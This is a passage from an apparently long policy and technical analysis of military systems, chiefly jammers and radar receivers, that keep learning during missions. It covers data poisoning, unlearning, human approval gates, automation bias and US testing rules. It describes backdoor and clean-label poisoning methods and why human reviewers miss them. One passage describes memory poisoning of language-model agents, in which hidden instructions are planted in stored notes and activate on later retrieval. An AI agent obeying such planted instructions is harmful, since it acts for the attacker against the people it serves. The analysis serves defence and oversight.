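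Other studies also report inconsistent results. *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied greatly with the type of attack, even when defenders had identified the poisoned data. But in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, one method removed a simple backdoor when defenders had identified only 10% of the manipulated examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, improved that method, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Still, *Position* (2026) cites Pawelczyk and colleagues' results as evidence that existing methods often leave poisoned behaviour in place.

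Removing data can even activate an attack. *Hidden Poison* describes an attacker who plants examples chosen to have little effect together, then gets the defender to delete some of them. In the one-number example, suppose 5% of readings are at +10, 5% are at −10 and the rest average 0. The false readings cancel out. If the defender finds and removes only those at −10, the average rises to about 0.53. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes a version in which deleting clean data activates a backdoor that the attacker planted during training.

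Unlearning is even harder for a jammer, because one false observation can lead it to abandon a countermeasure, which changes what it records afterwards. Removing that observation doesn't reveal how the radar would have responded if the jammer had kept using the countermeasure.

### Deleting stored records

Poisoning is easier to undo if the system adapts by storing records instead of changing parameters. Engineers could freeze a network that turns signals into features and let the system add entries to a signal library during the mission. The system would classify a new signal by finding the most similar entry. This could allow it to learn from a single observation, as Haigh wants.

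If three of a library's 500 entries are false, deleting them makes the system classify exactly as it would have if they had never been added, provided that nothing else depended on them. The system needs no retraining, and the other 497 entries stay as they were. The system can also delete every entry from one emitter or period if it has recorded where and when each entry came from.

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, can adapt in a similar way. They save notes about earlier tasks and retrieve the ones that seem relevant, while the model's parameters stay fixed. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 studied memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false facts or hidden instructions in these notes, for instance through a document the agent reads. The agent may behave normally until a later task causes it to retrieve the planted note.

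Deleting that note may not be enough, because the agent could already have summarised it, used it to write other notes, or shared it with other agents. If a false report contributes to four summaries, and each summary contributes to four further notes, the defender has 21 records to delete or rebuild. A signal library has the same problem if it merges several observations into one average entry, or if several aircraft copy entries from one another.

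The system should keep the original observations, record which entries it derived from them, and rebuild those entries after a deletion. It could also give records from unfamiliar sources an expiry time. These measures make false records easier to remove, but a person or software still has to distinguish a decoy's entries from those of a genuine new radar. Deleting the wrong set would remove a real threat from the aircraft's records.

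## Human approval of learned changes

An approval gate has an authorised person decide whether a record is false or an update is poisoned, so that it can be deleted or rejected. The protection this provides depends on what the person sees, how long they have to decide, and how well people make such judgements.

### Approving a change and approving an attack

Most policy on human control of military AI concerns attacks. The US Department of Defense requires designers of autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that operators carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of targeting.

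Approving a learned change affects every later decision the model makes, not just one attack. Approving each attack can't replace approving the change, because the crew judges each target partly by the label that the changed model gives it. Attack approval also doesn't protect against threats that the system has stopped reporting. If poisoning trains a receiver to label a missile-guidance radar as civil, the crew sees no target to approve or reject.

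In an undated opinion article for AFCEA, *DOD Policy Ignores Machine Learning*, US Army signal officer Captain Jason Nunes argues that the Pentagon should stop requiring tests after every software change. He considers the risk acceptable partly because a human must still order any use of physical force. That rule guards against a system that attacks without a human order, but it does much less to guard against one that has learned to give the human wrong information.

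### Four kinds of gate

| Gate | What the person sees | What the person could detect | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each update | The latest signal, the label the system gave it, and the proposed change | A wrong label on a familiar signal, or an unusually large change | The model stays as it was |
| Approval of a batch between sorties | Recordings from the whole flight and the combined effect of all the changes | Slow drift, or a conflict with other aircraft's recordings | The aircraft flies with the previous version |
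| Veto with a time limit | A short summary and a countdown | An obvious error | The change takes effect |
| Approval of flagged changes only | The changes that an automatic alarm selected, and its reason | Mistakes by the alarm, and poison that sets it off | The designer decides in advance |

Reviewing every update is a poor way to detect a gradual attack, because a reviewer might reasonably accept each small step. The display should therefore show how far the model has moved from its validated baseline as well as from its previous version.

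Reviewing learned changes between sorties gives analysts more time and evidence than reviewing them in flight, but it protects a flight only if the aircraft stores the changes it learns during that flight without applying them. If the aircraft applies them immediately, analysts can only decide which ones to keep for the next flight.

When a veto has a time limit, a learned change takes effect unless someone objects in time, so the veto works only if someone is paying attention at the right moment. After automated Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, Army Major General Michael Vane described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic", according to Breaking Defense. An enemy could send poisoned signals during that minute of panic, when operators are unlikely to use the veto.

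A person who reviews only the changes an alarm flags will not see those it misses, including changes caused by an attack designed to stay below the alarm's threshold.

*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a working prototype with a human approval step. The US Navy engineers who wrote it want a vision system that tracks aircraft on carrier decks and keeps learning at sea. Each classifier has two sets of weights, one in reserve and one that keeps changing. The changing set replaces the reserve set only if it meets the performance standards, the reserve set either fails them or performs worse, and a human supervisor approves. However, a software setting can turn off the approval requirement.

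The supervisor would have limited evidence for judging a learned change. Goodman and colleagues point out that the system cannot measure its accuracy on live data, so they use substitutes such as the model's confidence and how closely new images resemble its training data. In their experiments on images of rotated digits, these substitutes tracked accuracy fairly well. But the experiments did not test the approval step or include an attack, and a poisoned model can be confident when it is wrong.

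### The dispute over timing

Haigh rejects both post-mission learning and human supervision as too slow. In a 2026 interview on the podcast From the Crows' Nest, she said that conditions in the spectrum change much faster than a human can track. When a jammer's technique fails, she wants it to try something else next time. If a person must approve the change first, the jammer must keep using the failed technique while the person decides. Against a radar that can get the crew killed in under a minute, a one-minute review would come too late. People also can't perceive radio signals directly, so the reviewer would depend on a summary from the system under review.

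Nunes makes a similar argument about testing. He writes that seconds of delay lead to deaths in combat, and that requiring tests after every modification removes the advantage of machine learning and leaves the United States behind less cautious rivals such as China.

Haigh acknowledges that an adversary could manipulate unsupervised learning. When the interviewer asked whether engineers could harden an algorithm against this, she replied that they can never be sure, because an adversary can always find a new trick. She added that nobody can guarantee a human's performance either.

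In *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), Britain's Military Aviation Authority recommends that early uses of machine learning in military aircraft rely on models that "remain fixed" after training. It warns that adaptive systems with safety-related functions would be very hard to certify until engineers better understand how to assure them.

The strongest argument for this view is that all the evidence for a system's safety comes from the version that testers examined, and may not apply once the model has changed. A commander can't sensibly take responsibility for behaviour that no one has examined. Poisoning, which the British notice doesn't discuss, strengthens the argument because the enemy may have supplied the data behind the change. An enemy can also create urgency on purpose, so urgency is a weak reason to skip the review.

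Other governments have objected to weapons that change themselves, though mostly in narrower terms. In a 2022 working paper for the CCW GGE, a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons, China listed five features of unacceptable weapons. One was learning that expands a weapon's functions beyond human expectations. But the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* explains that the proposed ban covers only weapons with all five features, including being impossible to switch off. The ban would therefore apply to hardly any jammers that learn.

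France's Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021) defines fully autonomous lethal weapons as those programmed to be able to change their own rules of operation. A member of the committee, writing in War on the Rocks, called such weapons ethically unacceptable. US policy is more permissive. A passage quoted in Tradewind's guide to responsible AI, *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, requires a new senior review when changes to an autonomous weapon's algorithms take it outside the scope of the original approval. Officials could therefore approve a range of changes in advance.

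Beyrodt, a test design director, states in the slide set *Test Design Policies and Practices* (2023) that continuous operational testing of a system with AI "is not executable". If that is right, requiring a full operational test of every change would effectively forbid in-mission adaptation. Opponents of adaptation would accept that result, while Haigh would object that it leaves the aircraft defenceless against new threats.

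The two sides disagree less than they first appear to, because they mostly have different equipment in mind. The Military Aviation Authority's guidance covers systems that influence an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features, while Haigh discusses radio signals. They conflict most directly over self-protection jammers, which can get an aircraft destroyed even though they don't steer it.

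Even for a jammer, how much a delay for approval matters depends on how long the lesson stays useful. A one-minute review would be too slow for a lesson that is useful for only 30 seconds, but would take up less than 1% of the useful life of a lesson that lasts two hours. One of Haigh's charts shows a similar spread, in which mission planning and battle management take minutes to days and the analysis of individual signals takes seconds or less.

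A system could therefore apply an urgent lesson only to the current encounter and delete it afterwards unless a person approves it. An enemy might still win that encounter by teaching the system a false lesson, but couldn't use that lesson to affect the rest of the mission. Someone who thinks no unreviewed change should ever take effect would still object. The system would also have to tell when an encounter has ended, and an enemy might be able to manipulate that judgment.

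### How much one reviewer can do

A system that proposed an update every 10 seconds for two hours would require 720 decisions, or 12 hours of work at one minute each. Six reviewers could keep up, but each change would take effect at least a minute late. By then the system would have built at least five more updates on it. If the reviewer rejected the first, the system would have to discard or recalculate the rest.

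A single reviewer could examine only 120 of the 720 updates. If each update needs approval to take effect, the system loses what it learned in the other 600. If updates take effect unless vetoed, those 600 take effect without review, and a reviewer who catches 90% of the poisoned updates they examine would catch only 15% of all the poisoned ones.

Now suppose there are enough reviewers to check every update, 1% of updates are poisoned, and reviewers catch 90% of those but wrongly reject 5% of the genuine ones. Of the 720 updates, about 7.2 are poisoned. Reviewers reject about 6.5 of these and about 36 genuine updates, so only about 15% of the rejected updates are poisoned. If each update has the same 1% chance of being poisoned, there is still about an even chance that at least one poisoned update gets through.

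Reviewers who later learn that 85% of their rejections were mistakes have good reason to become more lenient, which would help the enemy. But if a heavier attack poisoned half of the updates, about 95% of the same reviewers' rejections would be correct.

An alarm that selects updates for review can reduce both the workload and the number of mistakes. If the alarm is as accurate as a human reviewer, it selects about 42 updates, which take 42 minutes to check instead of 12 hours. If the reviewer then judges those updates independently and equally well, they reject about six poisoned updates and two genuine ones, so 77% of the rejections are correct. However, the combination catches 81% of the poisoned updates instead of 90%. The benefit also depends on the reviewer having evidence that the alarm didn't use, because a reviewer who simply agrees with the alarm corrects none of its mistakes.

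If 1% of updates are poisoned at random, a single batch of all 720 has less than a 0.1% chance of containing no poisoned updates. Analysts who can only accept or reject the whole batch must either let some poisoned updates in or discard about 713 genuine ones. They need to be able to split the batch, for example by emitter. Inspecting every update would take three analysts four hours between flights.

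### How people respond to a machine's advice

The 90% and 5% in these calculations are assumptions, and the evidence that might replace them comes from related tasks. Researchers have measured whether people follow a machine's advice and whether they can recognise poisoned images. None of the experiments described here asked people to accept or reject updates to a model that was learning while in use.

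The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

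People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI relied on the AI most. They changed their answers about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. People changed their answers more often in the harder rounds. These figures include both good and bad changes, so they measure the AI's influence rather than people's errors. They suggest that a little familiarity with AI could make a reviewer easier to influence.

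Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. In trials in which the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

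The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the study can't show that it does, because the cadets had also volunteered, knew more about AI, and took the test three years after the public did.

The study reports that both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably too high. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, yet their 516 cadet trials are close to the 524 that the design should have produced in total for easy rounds with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include cadets who were already right and had no reason to change their answer. A true rate of 45% would be a serious problem for an approval gate, because a reviewer who refuses good updates stops the system from learning.

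Reviewers at an approval gate may have a harder task than the cadets in this experiment, who had plenty of reason to stay alert because the AI's advice was wrong about half the time. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review of earlier research that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A queue in which 99% of updates are sound would resemble the consistently accurate system. The cadets also followed advice nearly twice as often when the researchers described its source as thoroughly tested. Trusting a tested system more is generally sensible, but it could mislead a reviewer when poisoning has changed the system since its tests.

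Accidents show that people can approve a system's mistakes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how this happened with the US Army's Patriot air-defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot misidentified two coalition aircraft, and the resulting attacks killed three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a mode that required human confirmation, and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified target. Army guidance favoured automatic operation, training relied on rote drills, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged crews to trust it.

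The US Navy organised its similar AEGIS system differently. Several qualified sailors took part in identifying each track, and they had learned in training that the equipment could be wrong. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* nevertheless shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a descending military aircraft.

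These cases concern attacks rather than learned changes. Someone approving learned changes might be under less pressure if the review took place between flights, or might be under the same pressure with less information to review. In the air, a pilot or electronic warfare officer would have to judge updates while also trying to survive.

### Whether people can recognise poisoned data

People can often spot poisoned images that have the wrong label, such as a picture of a dog labelled "cat". *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) had three human experts review each poisoned image collection. When the attacker had changed only the labels, the experts removed 91.67% of the poisoned images. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that inspecting as few as 300 images could reveal about 20 poisoned ones with wrong labels.

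Poison with correct labels is much harder to recognise, because a person checking each label against its picture will find nothing wrong. The harm comes from what the model learns from the examples together, such as an association between a faint pattern and a particular category. The experts in the 2022 study largely failed to detect this kind of poison. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people who had been told about the typical signs of poisoning did no better than chance at finding the one poisoned image among five.

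Those participants at least knew that every group contained a poisoned image, and were looking at ordinary pictures, which people are used to interpreting. A reviewer of radar signals would instead see a plot or a table of measurements. Specialists can read these, but no human inspection study described here used radio data.

A genuine radar's crew can also poison the jammer's training data by behaving deceptively. The recording is accurate and correctly labelled, but what the jammer learns from it is false, so inspecting the recording more closely would not help.

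### Ways to help the reviewer

If poisoned data can look normal, reviewers may do better to examine how an update changes the model's behaviour than to inspect the data. The system could test the update on the same kind of reference set that an automatic output check uses and report, for instance, that 14 of 1,000 labels would change, 12 of them from "missile guidance" to "civil". An officer could assess those changes without understanding the model's parameters.

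*Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) comes closest to measuring whether people can spot a poisoned update. Fifteen people with computer science backgrounds tried to tell poisoned models from clean ones. The group that used the researchers' interactive tool for probing a model's behaviour did better than two groups with simpler tools. The result is encouraging but weak, because each group had only five people and the study tested finished models rather than updates. A display of changed labels would also miss any changes that don't show up on the reference set used to produce it.

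Supervisors could measure how well reviewers perform by planting some updates they know to be harmful and some they know to be sound, then counting the mistakes, while making sure that no harmful update could take effect. In the West Point experiment, the researchers likewise knew which advice was wrong and could measure how often people followed it. The experiment did not test whether planted cases keep reviewers alert.

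Small tests give only rough estimates. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 planted updates has a measured success rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The result also applies only to the kinds of poisoning the supervisors thought to plant. Each planted case takes a minute away from reviewing real updates, so planted cases are probably best used in training and in reviews between flights.

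Requiring two people to accept each change would catch more poisoned updates if they judge independently. With the accuracy assumed earlier, two reviewers would catch 99% of the poisoned updates, but they would also reject nearly 10% of the genuine ones, or about 70 out of 713, and the total work would double to 24 hours. If both look at the same misleading display, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the second reviewer will add little. Several people on the *Vincennes* were involved in identification and still got it wrong. That is only one case, and none of these sources measures how much a second approver improves decisions about learned changes.

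The aircraft could instead send difficult cases to specialists on the ground, which is known as reach-back. They could compare an update with intelligence and recordings from other aircraft, which might expose a decoy that looks convincing to a single receiver. Sending a small final layer takes little data, but the aircraft may have no working link, and transmitting can reveal its position.

The specialists would also need access to other units' data. In the podcast interview, Haigh said American electronic warfare data mostly stays within each platform type's community, and that permission to share is often a bigger obstacle than the technology. NATO has a standard format for exchanging reports of detected emitters in real time, but she said the United States had not adopted it. Reach-back also has no measured record for this use. It looks most practical for reviews between flights, or for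 aircraft that stay far enough from the enemy to keep a reliable link and wait several minutes for an answer.

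## Testing and authorising a system that will change

At an approval gate, a person judges each learned change. Before the mission, testers could instead examine the procedure that produces the changes. They would run the update rule and its safeguards through many simulated missions, some with poisoned data and some without, and measure how the system behaves after it has adapted.

Ordinary testing examines one finished model, and even that is difficult. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. These components can be unpredictable, opaque and sensitive to small changes in their inputs, and their behaviour depends in complicated ways on their training data. Frequent configuration changes make it even harder to generalise from any one test, and a system that learns in flight may change its configuration with every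 observation.

### Measuring what the system could become

Suppose testers run the learner from the one-number example through 1,000 simulated missions. The true value stays at 0, η is 0.1, and honest readings have a standard deviation of 1. The final estimates centre on 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.23. The testers then repeat the missions with 5% of the readings replaced by false readings of 10. The final estimates now centre on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.55. Testing only the starting model would have given an estimate of 0 in both cases.

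The wider spread matters as much as the shift. A poisoned mission that ends one standard deviation above the average has an error of more than 1, which almost never happens in the honest missions. A report that gave only the average error would not show this.

For a signal classifier, testers should measure the spread in behaviour by counting the labels that each adapted model changes on the reference recordings and identifying the emitters those labels concern.

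Running missions in pairs gives a more sensitive measurement. Both missions use the same honest signals and random numbers, but one contains a single false observation. In the one-number example, a reading that is 10 too high separates the two estimates by 1. The gap shrinks to 0.35 after ten more readings and to about 0.005 after 50, so the effect of the false reading fades. A jammer may behave differently, because one faked failure can alter everything it records afterwards, and the difference between the two missions may never disappear. Designers should know whether the effect of a false observation fades or persists in their system before it is used against an enemy.

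### What a useful test would need

Recorded signals are enough to test a receiver that only listens, but not a jammer, because a recording contains the radar's response only to the technique the aircraft used that day. If the simulated jammer chooses another technique, the testers need a model of how the radar and its crew would react. That model is probably the weakest part of the proposal, because engineers know least about the radars that make in-mission adaptation most necessary.

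The honest missions must include real change, or a system that never learned anything would get the best score. Testers can withhold some known radars from training, as they would when choosing R, and introduce them during the simulated flight.

Test missions with poisoned data need to vary how much of the data the enemy controls, when the attack comes and how much the enemy knows. A burst of false readings at a critical moment can do far more harm than the same number scattered through the mission, so testers should record the worst error during each mission as well as the final one.

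Testers should also record how long the alarm takes to sound after poisoning begins, how often it sounds in missions without poisoning, what fraction of genuine lessons the filter blocks, and whether the system works properly after a rollback. Each mission needs a comparison run in which the system never adapts.

Testing four contamination rates, three timing patterns, three levels of enemy knowledge, and missions with and without a new radar requires 72 combinations. At 300 missions each, that is 21,600 missions. If each mission represents two hours of flight and the simulator runs 100 times faster than real time, a single computer needs 18 days, which is manageable. Running the same missions in real time on one actual jammer would take almost five years, so only a small sample could use real equipment.

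If test missions are drawn at random, 300 without a serious failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on such missions is below about 1%. This bound doesn't cover an enemy who chooses signals deliberately. If one signal sequence in 10,000 defeats the system, 300 random trials have a 3% chance of including such a sequence, but an enemy who searches may find one and then use it every time. For the poisoned missions, people or software therefore need to search for the most damaging sequence, with full knowledge of the update rule and every safeguard.

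The result applies only to the version tested. If engineers change the learning rate, a filter threshold or the reset interval, they have changed F, and the adapted models may spread differently. Developers can also tune a system until it does well on one simulator. Keeping some of the test missions and attacks secret from them would reduce that problem.

No test of this kind on a jammer appears to have been published. The most similar experiments come from other fields. Press and colleagues used long image streams to show what repeated adaptation does to a model, but did not include an attacker. Su and colleagues included attackers but no feedback from the model's actions. Bose and colleagues came closest to the proposal's logic by choosing learning settings on practice problems and then attacking the learner on problems it had not seen. None of these experiments includes an emitter that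 reacts to being jammed.

### What the Pentagon's test manual requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of systems that use AI. Operational tests check whether a system works in realistic use, and live-fire tests check whether it can survive attack and have the intended effect on a target. Several of the manual's provisions are relevant to systems that learn in use.

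| Provision | Status | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test the learning algorithm by itself to evaluate the learning process | Optional | How many runs, and what result is good enough |
| Include data poisoning in live-fire tests | Mandatory | How strong the attacker should be, and whether he knows the defences |
| State when, how and how often models train, including during test events | Mandatory | Whether "continuously, in flight" is an acceptable answer |
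| Characterise unexpected behaviour as the system learns from the data it meets | Mandatory | How to do so before the system has met that data |
| Plan against operational data that could harm the model's behaviour | Mandatory | Which safeguards to use |
| Support monitoring of the fielded system, for example through the ability to revert to earlier versions | Mandatory, with reverting as an example | When to revert, and to which version |

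The first provision is close to the proposal above. The manual also notes that the same training data can produce different models in different runs, which is a good reason to test many runs. But it makes this kind of test optional, and it seems to be written mainly for training that ends before the system enters service. It describes a test dataset that assesses the model when "intended learning is complete", a point that a jammer that learns in flight never reaches.

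Its definition of data poisoning covers the manipulation of data used in training, validation or testing. Signals that a jammer learns from during a mission are training data, so the definition should cover poisoning them. But a test team could read the definition narrowly, corrupt only the dataset used before deployment, and claim to have met the requirement.

Other provisions of the manual would be easy to satisfy. Plans must track changes by versioning both the data and the model, which a system could do with little storage by saving a small final layer every second. The manual also requires an independent test dataset that developers never see and that allows for false or erroneous inputs. Testers could apply the same rule to whole simulated missions.

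The largest gap is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. The manual doesn't apply to it, or to generative AI and "other advanced types of AI", but is due to be updated when test procedures mature. The 2025 guidebook also leaves a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later releases. A classifier that learns to recognise new emitters therefore falls within the manual, but a jammer that learns which countermeasures work probably falls outside it. Guidance is therefore thinnest for the system most exposed to manipulation, since the jammer gets its feedback directly from the enemy. This is odd, because the manual mentions cognitive electronic attack among its examples of live-fire testing.

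### Directive 3000.09 and the retest rule

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force as well as missiles and guns, so it can cover jamming. It doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons, so a warning receiver that only informs the crew may be excluded. The same receiver could be covered as part of a weapon that identifies targets.

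The directive requires most autonomous weapons to be approved by three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts those that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. A self-protection jammer seems to fit that description, though the exemption depends on a separate directive about non-lethal weapons. The exemption covers only the senior review, so the testing rules still apply.

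Under those rules, a weapon must work as expected against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures. After initial operational testing, any change to the system must undergo "appropriate" verification and testing to ensure that critical safety features have not deteriorated. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can require additional tests of each new or revised operating state.

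This rule may forbid untested learning in flight, depending on what counts as a change. The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", and a list of learned parameters fits that definition. On that reading, a jammer that updates every ten seconds enters 720 new operating states in a two-hour flight, and the Director could demand tests of them all, which nobody could carry out during the flight.

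Alternatively, an operating state could mean a mode such as searching, jamming or standing by, and a change could mean something engineers do to the system. Learning would then be part of the system's normal operation, and initial testing would need to cover the update rule and the behaviour it can produce. This reading makes more practical sense, but only if somebody tests the learning process. Otherwise, it would let a system change without limit when only its first version had been tested. The directive's text is consistent with both readings.

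The retest rule's focus on critical safety features makes it easier for designers to comply, but compliance may give a misleading impression of safety. If a jammer has a fixed filter that blocks transmission on friendly frequencies, no learned change can weaken the filter, so a test before the mission could establish that it will survive any amount of learning. The jammer might therefore satisfy the rule but still learn to treat a missile-guidance radar as civil, which could get the aircraft shot down.

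In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but the waiver clause doesn't mention the testing rules. Congress has enacted a provision on notification of waivers under the directive, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

### A directive under revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the January 2023 text of the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as the first fixed revision cycle for the directive, which dates from 2012.

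*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 24 July 2026) argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. CSIS wants a larger change that would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets and directs force, as well as the drone or missile that delivers it. This could bring more learning software under the retest rule, including signal classifiers built into targeting systems, but it would not settle whether a learned update counts as a change.

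The deadline for the update was 3 September. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article from that week, still treated the update as unfinished, and no revised text appears to be public. The memorandum also orders the agencies concerned to bring their other policies into line, which should eventually affect the test manual. Standard methods for testing national-security AI were due on 3 October. White House officials review them before any publication, and some may be classified, so outsiders may never learn whether they cover in-mission adaptation.

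The memorandum sets a policy that no company or adversary should be able to disable, degrade or "materially modify" a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. An enemy who poisons the data a jammer learns from in flight is modifying it in this way. Taken literally, the policy would rule out any learning system that an enemy could materially alter. It was probably written with suppliers in mind, since contract clauses are one means of enforcing it. Even so, an official who had to authorise a learning jammer could reasonably ask its designers how they meet the policy.

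### Whether retesting holds back learning systems

Besides objecting that retesting is slow, Nunes argues in his undated AFCEA article that machine learning is a narrow technology for specific functions, so dropping the test requirement would not make weapons generally intelligent or hard to control. This addresses the fear of machines with their own aims, but not the risk of poisoning, which also works on narrow systems. The learner in the one-number example is about as narrow as a system can be, yet an enemy who supplies all its data can move it anywhere.

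CSIS argues more broadly that American caution also has drawbacks, because Russia is learning from every engagement in Ukraine. It recommends that the US military begin experimenting with autonomy in its own exercises, analyse missions systematically afterwards, and expand autonomy in stages. This supports gathering evidence faster more than it supports proceeding without it.

Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary a week after the memorandum about the risks of revising the directive quickly. He asked how the Pentagon would protect service members and allies if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. His letter concerned autonomous weapons in general, not learning during a mission.

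The 2023 retest rule is also more flexible than Nunes suggests, though his article may concern the 2012 version. It requires only "appropriate" testing and favours automated tools where feasible. The directive requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the system with new data. A good automated test suite might finish overnight, so the rule need not cause much delay for updates between flights.

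Faster testing doesn't solve the problem for updates during a flight, because a jammer that must respond within seconds can't wait even for a ten-minute test. Officials can forbid such updates, allow them untested, or test the process that produces them in advance. Nunes's objection counts against forbidding them, but it isn't a reason to prefer untested updates to a tested process.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

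The US medical-device regulator already authorises some changes to devices in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make to a device's software and how it will check them. Once the regulator accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking a new authorisation for each one.

Under Directive 3000.09, a modified weapon needs a new senior review only if it falls outside the scope of the original approval. If that approval covered an update rule and a permitted range of results, learning within that range would arguably need no further review.

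A plan for a jammer might allow changes only to the final layer, and only within a distance R of the validated baseline. It might also freeze the weights for the most dangerous known radars. Each update would have to leave at least 99% of the labels on the reference recordings unchanged. If an update failed this test, the system would return to its baseline. The plan would also state which emitters and conditions the tests covered, and require the aircraft to bring back a record of every change. An official could approve the plan without knowing which parameters the system would have an hour into the flight.

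The comparison with medicine is limited because a manufacturer can usually check an updated model before releasing it to hospitals, and patients don't alter their scans to mislead the model. During a mission, software would have to make every check within seconds, on data that an enemy may have chosen. Some checks would also depend on recordings that contain no example of the new threat.

Under the directive, a substantial change in "expected adversarial countermeasures" can also take a weapon outside its approval. If the enemy invents a new method of poisoning, the system could leave the approved scope while every parameter stays within R, possibly without anyone aboard knowing. Analysts might discover this only after the flight, so a plan needs a way to quickly revoke the whole fleet's permission to learn.

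Advance approval seems easiest to defend where engineers can limit the consequences of the system learning something false. For example, it could allow the system to add a new emitter whose score cannot displace those of known dangerous radars, or to revise its estimate of a countermeasure's success for the current encounter only. Permission to relabel a known missile-guidance radar as harmless is much harder to justify, because one successful attack could be fatal and learning this in flight has little benefit.

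This partly answers the objection that commanders can't take responsibility for behaviour that nobody has examined. Testers would have examined a large sample of the behaviour the plan allows, and commanders would know its limits. Someone who shares the British Military Aviation Authority's preference for fixed models could reply that a sample from a simulator is no substitute for testing the model that flies. That reply seems right for equipment that steers the aircraft, but when a jammer faces a radar that its fixed model can't recognise, there are no useful test results for the fixed model either.

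### How the safeguards affect one another

Any realistic plan would combine several safeguards, and some combinations are stronger than their parts. An alarm and a step cap are a good example. Suppose the learner in the one-number example becomes dangerous when its estimate is 6 from the truth, and an alarm detects any error above 3 whenever it runs. An enemy who supplies every reading, each 10 above the current estimate, moves it by 1 per reading. The estimate could be just under 3 at one check and reach 6 three readings later, so the alarm must run every three readings. With a step cap of 0.1, the same movement takes 30 readings. In general,

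alarm threshold + (largest step × readings between checks) ≤ tolerable error.

The cap lets the alarm run a tenth as often, but it doesn't stop the attack, and an enemy can still hold the estimate at 2.9. The cap also slows learning from genuine data, so the designer gives the alarm more time by using time that the crew may need.

A filter can supply a limit that a certificate assumes, such as r in the bound εr from the one-number example. A filter centred on the validated baseline can enforce a fixed limit, but one centred on the current estimate can't, so engineers have to prove the bound for the filter and the update rule together. Adding a filter to a system may invalidate its existing certificate if the filter also discards honest data that the proof relied on.

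Filters can undermine robust learning rules in the same way. Suppose an attacker supplies 30% of the readings and the system learns from their median, which tolerates contamination below 50%. The radar then changes mode, and an outdated filter rejects 60% of the honest readings but accepts all of the attacker's. The attacker's share of the accepted data rises to about 52%, enough to move the median as far as the filter allows. Each safeguard works as designed, but the combination fails at 30% contamination, which the median alone would tolerate.

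Rollback and parameter bounds both depend on the saved version. Suppose analysts accept each flight's adapted model as the baseline for the next. If the bound R is 5, an enemy who pushes the estimate to its limit on every flight can move it 20 from its original value in four flights without exceeding the bound. Rolling back to the latest baseline would then restore a poisoned model. Engineers can prevent this by keeping the original version and measuring total movement from it, and by running the full set of tests on each new baseline instead of only comparing it with the previous one.

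One safeguard can also remove data that another needs. An alarm that receives only the data that passed a filter may miss a burst of rejected signals that would have revealed an attack. Kloft and Laskov's detector avoids this by raising an alarm when rejections are frequent. But an enemy can trigger such an alarm deliberately, and signals from a genuine new radar can also set it off.

Each added safeguard can block more genuine updates. If four automatic checks each independently block 5% of genuine updates, together they block about 19%. Enough checks could make a system very hard to poison simply because they prevent it from learning much at all.

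### Whether stacked defences hold

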